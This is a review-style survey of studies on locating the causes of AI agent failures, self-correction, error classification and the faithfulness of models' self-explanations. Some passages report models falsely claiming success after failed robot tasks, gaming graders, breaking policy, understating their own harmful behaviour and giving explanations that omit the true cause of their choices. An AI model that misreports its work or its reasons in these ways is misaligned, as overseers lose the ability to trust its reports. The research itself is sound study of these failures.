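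Agreement with other models about the decisive step was a poor predictor of success in fixing it. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87 percent of the runs, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth in causal repair. Always choosing the last step did not work either. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to do this, its score fell from 45 to 28 points.

They also tested whether models that can explain a failure afterward can prevent it. In this version, the model watched the same runs as they unfolded, mixed with runs that would succeed, without knowing which would fail. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could replace only one action per run. Four models did both tasks on the 62 failing runs.

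| Model | Causal repair after the fact | Causal repair when supervising live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45 | +31 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37 | +33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47 | +46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32 | +36 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's two scores differed significantly. When supervising, it tended to step in early, and 81 percent of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy. For the other supervisors, the share was 41 to 48 percent. An agent that has read the right document can still make the same mistake later, and by then the supervisor has used its one intervention. Most of the 62 runs came from one small model in one simulated shop, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

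### The case for running the counterfactual

Reading a transcript can show that something went wrong before a failure, but not that it caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an earlier study in which agents often failed to check their work in successful runs too, so a skipped check in a failed run may have made no difference.

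Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should test the claim. They would restore the run partway through, change only the part of the history blamed for the failure, and let the same agent continue. The change might correct an earlier error, attribute the same text to a different source, substitute harmless text of the same length, or insert an error where there was none. If the earlier error also changed the outside world, such as by making a payment, correcting the text is not enough and the replay has to start before the payment. They would also accept an untested diagnosis from a method that had proved accurate on a representative set of tested cases.

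Second, they demand measuring whether the restored run behaves like the original. In their experiment, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The five copies restored from each state always matched one another, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and including it removed every difference. The final grade was the same in all cases. A fixed program chose the actions, so the experiment does not show whether a model would have behaved differently.

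How exact a replay needs to be depends on its use. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs of agents using simulated phone and shopping apps. With the documented settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in their printed text, database changes and test results. When the random numbers were also reset before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of this gap of 26 runs came from trivial differences in printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, the gap shrank to 4.

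A comparison of success rates, such as causal repair, does not need an exact match as long as both sets of continuations start from the same restored state. Replay is harder outside a simulation because an agent cannot take back a real email and websites change. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

### Telling a slip from a recurring cause

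Once replay has located the decisive step, resampling it ten times from the same history shows whether the error tends to return. If the error returns once, the recurrence rate is probably between 2 and 40 percent, by the interval formula Shah uses, and the original error was likely a slip. But an agent that occasionally picks a wrong procedure would give the same count, so the agent's actions are still worth reading. If the error returns nine times, the rate is probably between 60 and 98 percent, and something is causing it to recur.

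A repeated error at one step may come from something the agent committed to earlier in the run. Suppose the refund agent has read an old policy, under which the correct refund is €20, and issues €20 in nine out of ten resamples of step 40. The error could come from the old policy or from a faulty way of calculating refunds. To find out which, a developer can replace the old policy in the history with the current one and resample step 40. If the agent now issues the correct €12, its calculation was sound and the fault lies earlier.

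The developer can then resample step 5. If the agent opens the old policy once in ten attempts, the original choice was probably a slip. If it does so nine times, it may have a general habit, such as opening the first policy in any list, or something particular to this shop may be misleading it, such as an old file labeled "current". To find out which, the developer has to try the agent on other tasks.

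Real runs show both patterns. When the agent in the run with the incomplete email continued from its original refund at step 42, it wrote a satisfactory email in three of five attempts, so that error was at least partly due to chance. Among Luan and colleagues' 536 failures, by contrast, the same failure returned in 68 percent of complete reruns and in 81 percent of replays that kept the history up to the faulty step. The higher rate in the replays suggests that earlier steps made some of these failures more likely.

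Stronger agents may have fewer recurring failures. Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeated failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which succeeded on 92 percent of their late-delivery tasks. In 210 attempts, they found only three tasks that it failed at least twice in three tries. When they replayed those failures without any fix, the model succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time, so three tries had been too few to show that the errors were recurring.

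A model can find the decisive step and still misidentify the kind of error made there. With Deng and colleagues' method, the model GLM-5.2 found the right step in 80 percent of the *Who&When Pro* runs but named the right kind of error in only 41 percent, so in at least 39 percent it found the right step but named the wrong kind of error. Even a correct category, such as a wrong tool parameter, can include both execution slips and method errors.

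## How well models find, correct and classify their own mistakes

Finding a faulty step and naming the kind of error are separate tasks, as GLM-5.2's results illustrate. To learn from a failure, a model also has to notice beforehand that something is wrong, and repair it afterward. Suppose a model is asked how much fence is needed to enclose a circular pond 10 meters across, and it answers 78.5 meters. It notices the error if it judges that 78.5 is wrong, and locates it if it points to the line where it squared the radius. It names the kind of error if it recognizes that it made a method error by using the formula for area, and did not just miscalculate. It repairs the answer if it writes 31.4.

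A model can do some of these tasks without the others. If a user tells it to check its work, it may solve the problem again and get 31.4 without noticing a mistake, or suspect a mistake but replace 78.5 with another wrong number. Many studies report only whether answers improve after a review, and call any improvement self-correction. In these studies, a poor result could come from failure at any of the tasks, and an improvement is weak evidence that the model knew what it had done wrong.

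### Reviewing a finished answer

Early studies reported large gains from telling a model to review its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop, which prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5 percent after one review and 89 percent after two. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could locate the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there was none. The best model, GPT-4, succeeded 52.9 percent of the time, on tasks where people without special training almost always agreed. A 2024 survey, *When Can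 LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues), concluded that no study had reliably shown self-correction in general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting the model itself. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and after large-scale training.

Simple arithmetic explains how a review can do harm. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of problems, and a review fixes a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

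(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

A model that is right 95 percent of the time and fixes half of its errors gains 2.5 percentage points, but it loses that gain if it also spoils 2.6 percent of its right answers. In one of Tyen and colleagues' tasks, a repair method that was given the locations of the mistakes fixed 43.9 percent of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7 percent of right ones. By their calculation, those rates would raise one model's accuracy from 50 to 68.6 percent but lower another's from 99 to 92.8 percent. So the more accurate a model is, the more the benefit of a review depends on identifying the wrong answers and leaving the others alone.

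The main change since then is that reasoning models check and revise their working before they answer. A separate review at the end therefore matters less, and researchers now often plant an error partway through an answer to see whether the model recovers.

### A model's own error and the same error from a user

When a model lets an error stand, it may not know better, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks, and the text makes it look as though the model itself has just answered 3 and can continue writing. Tsui defines

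blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

Tsui tested 14 open, non-reasoning models and found an average blind spot of 64.5 percent, where the blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when an error is the model's own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error, but only 28 percent of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 65 percent. The errors ranged from trivial wrong answers to mistakes that other models had made on competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent. A later paper, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), reports that changing the label for who produced a passage affects whether models openly flag its errors.

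Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 12 percent of the errors planted in its own output. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87 percent, slightly above the 84 percent it reached with reasoning on. These models evidently could correct the errors but seldom started to without that prompt.

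Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Most example answers in ordinary training sets are free of errors, and the typical one contains no word such as "wait" or "hold on", while solutions written by reasoning models typically contain dozens. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 solutions from reasoning models, and its blind spot on mathematics shrank by 76 percent, even though more than 98 percent of the solutions concerned other subjects. (A later section covers such training.) With a smaller blind spot, the model was still unreliable. It reached the right answer after only 62 percent of the errors planted in its own work on the easiest problems and 23 percent on the hardest.

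Tests with planted errors also exaggerate how much attributing a model's mistakes to someone else would help in practice. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. Pasting a model's answer into a new conversation, as if someone else had written it, will therefore probably help only modestly.

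Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from a similar test. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, then had another model corrupt them, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division. The first model then continued from the corrupted text as if it had written it. The table gives accuracy with and without the corruption for four of the seven models, on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

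| Model | GSM8K, untouched | GSM8K, corrupted | MATH-500, untouched | MATH-500, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% | 59% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 75% | 52% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95% | 66% | 86% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 96% | 89% | 92% | 90% |

Silver and colleagues stress that even models without reasoning training, such as Llama, often recover, but their results are closer to Tsui's than the two conclusions suggest. In Silver and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B kept a little under half of its normal accuracy on grade-school problems. In Tsui's test on such problems, the model's accuracy after its own errors was about 31 percent of its accuracy after a user's errors. In both studies, the model sometimes recovered but often didn't, and reasoning models did much better.

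Most of the planted errors were slips, and fairly easy to catch. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, Llama's corrupted working used an overtime rate of 1.5, and the model noticed that the problem gave the rate as 1.2. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6. A faulty method may contradict nothing in the problem, as with the pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they planted no errors that change the whole approach to a problem. Recovery from a corrupted number is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice a faulty method.

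### Whether it helps to know where the error is

*Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024) points out that a system may be able to spot a faulty step without having the right answer. Whether that helps depends on what the system does next. Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, and marked the first wrong step in each, using human annotators for most tasks. A repair program deleted that step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 rewrite the step up to eight times, until it came out differently, and finish the solution. For comparison, they did the same from a step chosen at random. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right.

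| Task | True location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18% | 11% |
| Closing nested brackets | 18% | 5% |

Using the mistake's location roughly doubled the number of wrong answers corrected, though most stayed wrong. The program discarded the bad step and PaLM 2 generated a new one, so the model did not have to diagnose its mistake. The title's claim that models "can correct" errors therefore means that resampling from the right place often helps.

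Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, seems to have found the opposite. Li gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and kept the wrong solutions. Each model then judged whether its own wrong solutions were correct and tried to repair them, with and without a hint about where the error was.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Noticed | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a hint |
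|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

In Li's table, hints cut the number of errors that GPT-3.5 and Claude repaired roughly in half, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with hints and five without. The DeepSeek result conflicts with the abstract's claim that hints hurt all three models.

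The most important difference between the studies is where the error locations came from. Tyen and colleagues used the true locations, whereas Li had each model locate its own error and did not check how often it was right. In Tyen and colleagues' tests, PaLM 2 correctly located the error in at most 25 percent of the solutions. When they simulated less accurate locations, the repairs outweighed the damage on most tasks only once about 60 to 70 percent of the locations were correct. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in students' work even when they could see a correct solution.

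Li also left the wrong solution in front of the model, while Tyen and colleagues' program removed the faulty part. Cheng and colleagues found that a wrong solution in the prompt makes new attempts more like it. A hint that points to the line with the error may strengthen this effect by implying that the other lines are correct.

The two studies also used different baselines. Tyen and colleagues compared each repair with leaving the answer alone, and by that standard even a random location helped somewhat. Li compared reviews with a hint to reviews without one. The reviews with hints still fixed 13 to 27 percent of the wrong answers, so they were better than no review for answers already known to be wrong. Tyen and colleagues have the larger set, with about 1,500 wrong answers on five tasks against Li's 346 on one, but theirs all came from a single model.

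Later evidence favors hints that locate errors precisely. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a separate detector to mark suspicious parts of wrong solutions, which GPT-4o-mini then revised. GPT-4o-mini fixed 11.4 percent of the solutions on the first revision when the detector marked particular words, and 8.9 percent when it marked whole paragraphs.

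### Noticing errors, and how deep they go

In Li's tests, the share of errors that models noticed ranged from 10 to 82 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because Li asked the models to judge only wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100 percent, so GPT-3.5 may have scored higher than Claude just because it was more likely to call any solution wrong.

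*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing models only on wrong responses can be misleading. It tested whether five small open models could tell if a student's response contained a mistake, given either the response alone or the whole preceding conversation as well. With the conversation, the models flagged a mistake about 80 percent of the time, up from 56. All five therefore seemed to improve on two data sets that contained only wrong responses. On a third that also contained correct ones, all five got worse. They caught more of the mistakes but recognized only 20 percent of the correct responses, down from 44.

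Claude corrected 29 percent of its errors but detected 10 percent, so it must have fixed some without detecting them, probably by solving the problem again. Li did not measure how many errors a fresh attempt would have fixed. With up to three rounds of review, Claude corrected 61 percent of its errors and GPT-3.5 corrected 68 percent. But these figures don't count any right answers that the same rounds would have turned into wrong ones, which was the problem Huang and colleagues had found.

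Li explains the repair rates with an "error depth hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make fewer errors, but the ones that remain are deeper and harder to repair. Li had each model sort its own errors into three types: calculation, setup and logic. Calculation errors are close to execution slips, while the other two are closer to method errors.

| Type of error | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
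|---|---|---|---|
| Setup or interpretation | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| Logic | 33% | 13% | 25% |
| Calculation | 22% | 62% | 37% |

If the hypothesis is right, telling method errors from slips will matter more as models improve, because rechecking the arithmetic will fix fewer of the remaining failures. The hypothesis is plausible, but this evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, repaired 5 of its 30 errors, and the confidence interval for that rate, 6 to 35 percent, includes the other two models' rates. Li presumably has labels for only some of DeepSeek's 30 errors, because the table gives a share of 44 percent and no whole number out of 30 rounds to that. Nobody checked the labels, and a model that misunderstood a problem may well misjudge why it failed. A more direct test would compare how often the same model repairs each type of error, which Li does not report.

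### Knowing the cause and carrying out the repair

A model that knows where it made a mistake must still work out what went wrong. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters by telling models progressively more about their failures. The models controlled a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, using camera images and movement commands. Xie and colleagues distinguish slips from traps. A slip, such as a missed grasp, is an error the robot can usually fix by trying again. In a trap, the usual approach fails because of something hidden. In one task, for example, the robot has to put cubes into a box with a nearly invisible lid. Lowering the cubes from above fails however precisely the robot does it, so a trap amounts to a method error on that task, though the same approach may be right for an open box.

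For eight tasks with traps of this kind, researchers took each model's failed first attempts and gave a fresh copy of the model one more try. They did this twice for each failure. Every level of feedback included the levels above it.

| What the model learned about the failure | Claude Opus 5.5 (15 failures) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (18 failures) | GPT-6 Astra (14 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the attempt failed | 43% | 28% | 29% |
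| How far the result was from the goal | 53% | 25% | 50% |
| The hidden cause | 93% | 61% | 71% |
| A repair known to work | 83% | 58% | 86% |

Opus recovered almost every time once it knew the cause, so it had lacked the diagnosis. Sonnet still failed about four times in ten, even when given a working repair. Much of its trouble was in execution, as it held the object on its first grasp 30 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Opus. GPT-6 Astra improved when told the cause and improved further when given the repair. Each model was retrying its own failures, so the columns can't be used to rank the models. Opus did slightly worse with the repair than with the cause alone, which Xie and colleagues attribute to following instructions too rigidly, but the difference is only three runs out of 30.

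The models' explanations often confused the two kinds of failure. When the GPT models and Opus missed the cause, they blamed a slip in movement in 51 percent of attempts and adjusted the speed, force or distance. In another 33 percent, they took the odd behavior to be a normal part of the scene. Opus 5.5 helped label these explanations, and people reviewed the labels. The models then repeated the choice that had failed. In 36 attempts at the task with the lid, no model removed the lid. In another task, a card with one heavy end tips off a shelf if the robot slides it out heavy end first. After failing that way, GPT-6 Astra and Opus chose the heavy end again in 10 of 11 retries.

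Models sometimes noticed something odd without concluding that they had failed. In two tasks where failure was hard to see, the models claimed success after 85 percent of their failed attempts. In 69 percent of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus, the model had noticed something unexpected and explained it away. On one attempt with the lid, the gripper stopped about two centimeters too high, and Opus concluded that the cube had reached the bottom of the box. Telling Opus to verify every part of the goal raised its success rate from 0 to 13 percent, while telling it the cause of the failure raised the rate to 88 percent.

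A record of earlier attempts helped Opus, unlike the wrong solutions in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics problems. Each task came in three versions, and among the versions that restarted from the original scene after a failure, Opus failed 57 on the first attempt. Within two more attempts, it solved 36 of these when it kept its full history, 29 when it kept only a list of robot states, images and results without its earlier reasoning, and 14 when it kept nothing. The robot's record contains new evidence, such as the height at which the gripper stopped, whereas a wrong solution to a mathematics problem contains only what the model could have worked out itself.

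Xie and colleagues also wrote instructions to reduce confusion between slips and traps. They told GPT-6.1 Sol to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements and, after each failure, to change a named choice, such as which end to pull, not just the speed or force. Its success rate within three attempts rose from 75 to 90 percent. The instructions also included other advice, such as rechecking finished steps, so the gain does not come from better diagnosis alone.

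### Naming the kind of error

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can classify errors when people have agreed on the right label. They took 100 moments from online mathematics lessons when a student made a mistake. Two researchers labeled each moment independently, then resolved their disagreements. The labels included "procedural slip", for a correct strategy carried out wrongly, and "conceptual gap", for a wrong mathematical idea. The other labels covered uncertainty, the wrong operation, numbers taken from a different problem, and cases where the transcript had too little evidence to decide.

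GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 correctly identified 22 percent of the slips and called 61 percent of them conceptual gaps. These figures come from only 18 labels on six slips, four of them correct and 11 of them conceptual gaps, so the true rates could be quite different. The models' tendency to diagnose conceptual gaps is better supported, because that was also the most common wrong label for every other category. The researchers classified 21 of the 100 cases as having too little evidence to tell, while each model did so for only 9 or 10. In one case, a student's answer to a division problem broke off halfway, after two correct steps, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

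The models made many of the same mistakes, which shows in how often they agreed. Cohn and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two researchers at first agreed on 71 of the 100 cases. They would have agreed on about 30 by chance, so their kappa was about 0.59. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.60 against the researchers' final labels but between 0.76 and 0.78 against one another, so judging the labels' accuracy by the models' agreement would have overestimated it. A majority vote of the three models did no better than the best single model, and neither did a stronger Gemini model with maximum reasoning.

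The models matched the final labels about as well as the two researchers had matched each other, so part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. A transcript leaves out the student's written work, and sometimes there may be no single right label. But two people who disagree at random can improve their labels by discussing them, while models that share a bias will tend to confirm one another's mistakes.

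These errors were made by students, and the models may not show the same bias when they classify their own. In LEAF, the models showed the opposite bias and tended to mistake traps for slips. That might be because models judge their own failures more leniently, or because Xie and colleagues built their tasks around hidden traps, while people reading a tutoring transcript expect to find misunderstandings. Tsui's method could help separate these explanations by presenting the same failure to a model once as its own and once as a user's, and asking it to classify the error each time.

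Studies that use a model to label errors have the same problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o's labels to report that planning errors fell fastest during training. If GPT-4o also tends to mistake slips for deeper errors, some of those planning errors were slips. A constant bias would affect the size of the planning category more than its trend, but nobody has checked whether the bias was constant.

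A model that is good at noticing errors is not necessarily good at naming them. Lee and colleagues tested their five models on both tasks. They measured noticing on the data set that also contained correct responses, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model catches more mistakes and raises fewer false alarms. To test naming, they asked each model to pick the right misconception from a list of 55, and the table shows each model's best naming result across five ways of asking.

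| Model | Noticing a mistake (F1) | Naming the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.47 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.44 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 | 33% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.35 | 48% |

Of the five models, Mistral was the best at noticing mistakes and the worst at classifying them. Five models are too few to establish a general relationship between the two abilities, but they are enough to show that a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

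A correct diagnosis helps only if the model uses it. Lee and colleagues told the same five models what a student's misconception was and had them teach the student, played by GPT-5-mini. The student then solved a new problem 77 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent when the tutors received a deliberately wrong diagnosis and 79 percent when they received none. These differences are small enough to be chance. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated students may have recovered after almost any explanation. In LEAF, by contrast, learning the true cause more than doubled the recovery rate of all three models. Those models were much stronger, and the robot in LEAF cannot complete a task by accident if, for example, it leaves the lid on.

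## Whether a model's account of its own method is accurate

To classify its own error, a model has to identify the procedure it followed. Suppose it used the area formula on the pond problem but reports that it used the circumference formula and made a multiplication error. It will recheck the multiplication and keep the wrong formula, even if it can apply both formulas correctly.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

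Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model's account of its method differed from its actual computation. Researchers traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. Another determined that the last digit was 5, because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

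This is probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn mental arithmetic without them. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the model may use more than the two paths. The finding also concerns sums done without written steps. A model that writes out each column is probably doing something closer to what it describes.

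The difference matters when the answer is wrong. If a model answers 85, its account of its method implies that it forgot to carry. But if it actually combines an estimate with a last digit, the estimate was too low, and advice to carry more carefully would address a step it never performed.

The errors that models make in longer sums don't fit the textbook account well either. Bie and colleagues found that wrong carries cluster around columns that add up to 9 or 10, where a slightly inaccurate estimate would produce the wrong carry. Someone who adds column by column and sometimes forgets to carry should forget about as often when a column adds up to 15 as when it adds up to 10. Models also write the leftmost digit first, before the columns that the carry comes from. Bie and colleagues tested different models from the one Anthropic traced, so the match is only suggestive.

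*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a model's account of itself. An account is faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. A model could give a faithful but ungrounded account by correctly guessing its own behavior from what similar models usually do.

### Explanations that help predict behavior

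Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its other answers. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

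NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, so the NSG is 30 percent. A negative value means the explanations mislead the predictor on average.

The study covered 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions on topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. In most data sets, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11 and 37 percent. The average NSG was 43 percent for diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas.

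Some explanations were badly misleading. For 5 to 15 percent of them, depending on the model, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its stated principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

An explanation of a method can't be used to predict which run will contain a one-off error, so a model's inconsistency limits its NSG. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 36 percent, whereas a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have scored 78 percent, so most of the explanations' shortfall from a perfect score came from something other than chance.

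Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

They take the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. The difference is consistent and appears even for the Gemma models, which answer directly and so have no private reasoning to draw on. But it is small, because another model's explanation provides 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a sensible account of why any model would give that answer. Such an account would probably help least when the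 model has used an unusual faulty method that an outsider would not think of.

### Self-descriptions that fit any model

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way in different situations. In one test, models predicted how often they would give up a correct answer when the user objected, for each of many academic subjects. The researchers measured the actual rates and calculated their correlation with the predictions, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no relationship. They also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average over all nine tests and the results for five of them.

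| Behavior | Prediction about itself, from a description | Prediction about itself, having seen the test questions | Prediction about AI agents in general, having seen them | Other models' actual behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tests | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Answering correctly, by subject | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Giving in to objections | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Gaming the grader | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
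| Misusing tools under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Breaking policy as an agent | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The row on correct answers is the closest to diagnosis. Other models' failures predict which subjects a model will get wrong much better than the model's own predictions do. However, models mostly struggle with the same subjects, and only about 4 percent of the variation was specific to a particular model, so self-knowledge could add little. The policy test is more informative because nearly all the variation there was specific to the model. Self-prediction still reached only 0.11, perhaps partly because the models saw only the opening of a long interaction.

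When asked to predict their own behavior, models on some tests denied it. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would give in to objections 0 percent of the time. Models working from a description predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and they predicted higher rates of correct answers for themselves. Models also did not make good use of their own records. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a model's behavior from its past results better than that model did from the same results (0.28 against 0.19). Frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones.

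These results are compatible with the positive ones, because Mayne and colleagues tested explanations of a single answer against very similar cases, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation behind one answer may contain a record of what shaped that answer, but not a general rate. If so, a model should be better at reporting what it did on one problem than at judging whether it will do the same again. Resampling can measure recurrence without asking the model to predict it.

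Neither study found that a model knows much more about itself than an outsider could work out. Other experiments have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one in which a model trained to predict its own behavior did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, concludes that models may have privileged access to their own workings on some tasks, though not universally or reliably.

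### Causes that explanations leave out

An explanation can omit the main cause of an error. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models had to explain their choice, three of the four tested attributed it to the expert in less than 2 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent.

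When a prompt includes an expert's answer, a model may adopt that answer instead of solving the problem. This is a method error, but the model's explanation may give other reasons for the choice. A developer who believed the explanation would try to correct those reasons. Running the question again without the expert's answer would reveal the real cause.

Irrelevant wording can also change what a model reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), Szeider gave four frontier models from 2025 an impossible task, in which a program rejected everything they submitted, and had them rate their own distress from 1 to 7 at each step. One of their tools did nothing useful, but its description said that it cleared internal caches and returned the system to a neutral state. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although the task was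 still impossible. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. Two of the four models still showed the effect when told to ignore such language and rate only their progress.

These ratings concern a model's supposed state rather than its method, so they are only indirect evidence about diagnosis. They do suggest that a developer's question about a mistake should not hint at a cause, because a model asked whether it was careless may give an answer shaped by the word "careless".

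### Training models to describe themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) established the answers to three kinds of question by experiment, then trained models on them. The first kind asked what sort of text activates a particular internal feature. The second asked how the output would change if someone replaced part of the model's internal state with the matching part from a different prompt. The third asked how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: B". The table shows how often three models answered the second and third kinds completely correctly when asked about Qwen3-8B.

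| Model giving the explanation | Replaced internal state | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 5% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64% | 83% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 9 percent of cases, but the answer changed in about half. Most of the improvement came from training, since even Llama learned to explain Qwen fairly well, but Qwen was still clearly better at explaining itself. That advantage may come more from similar internals than from being the same model. On the questions about internal features, the older Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as that model explained itself, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did no better.

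Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so its explanations describe the model as it was before training. Blandfort and Pawar ran into this problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behavior, and the gains did not transfer broadly to other behaviors.

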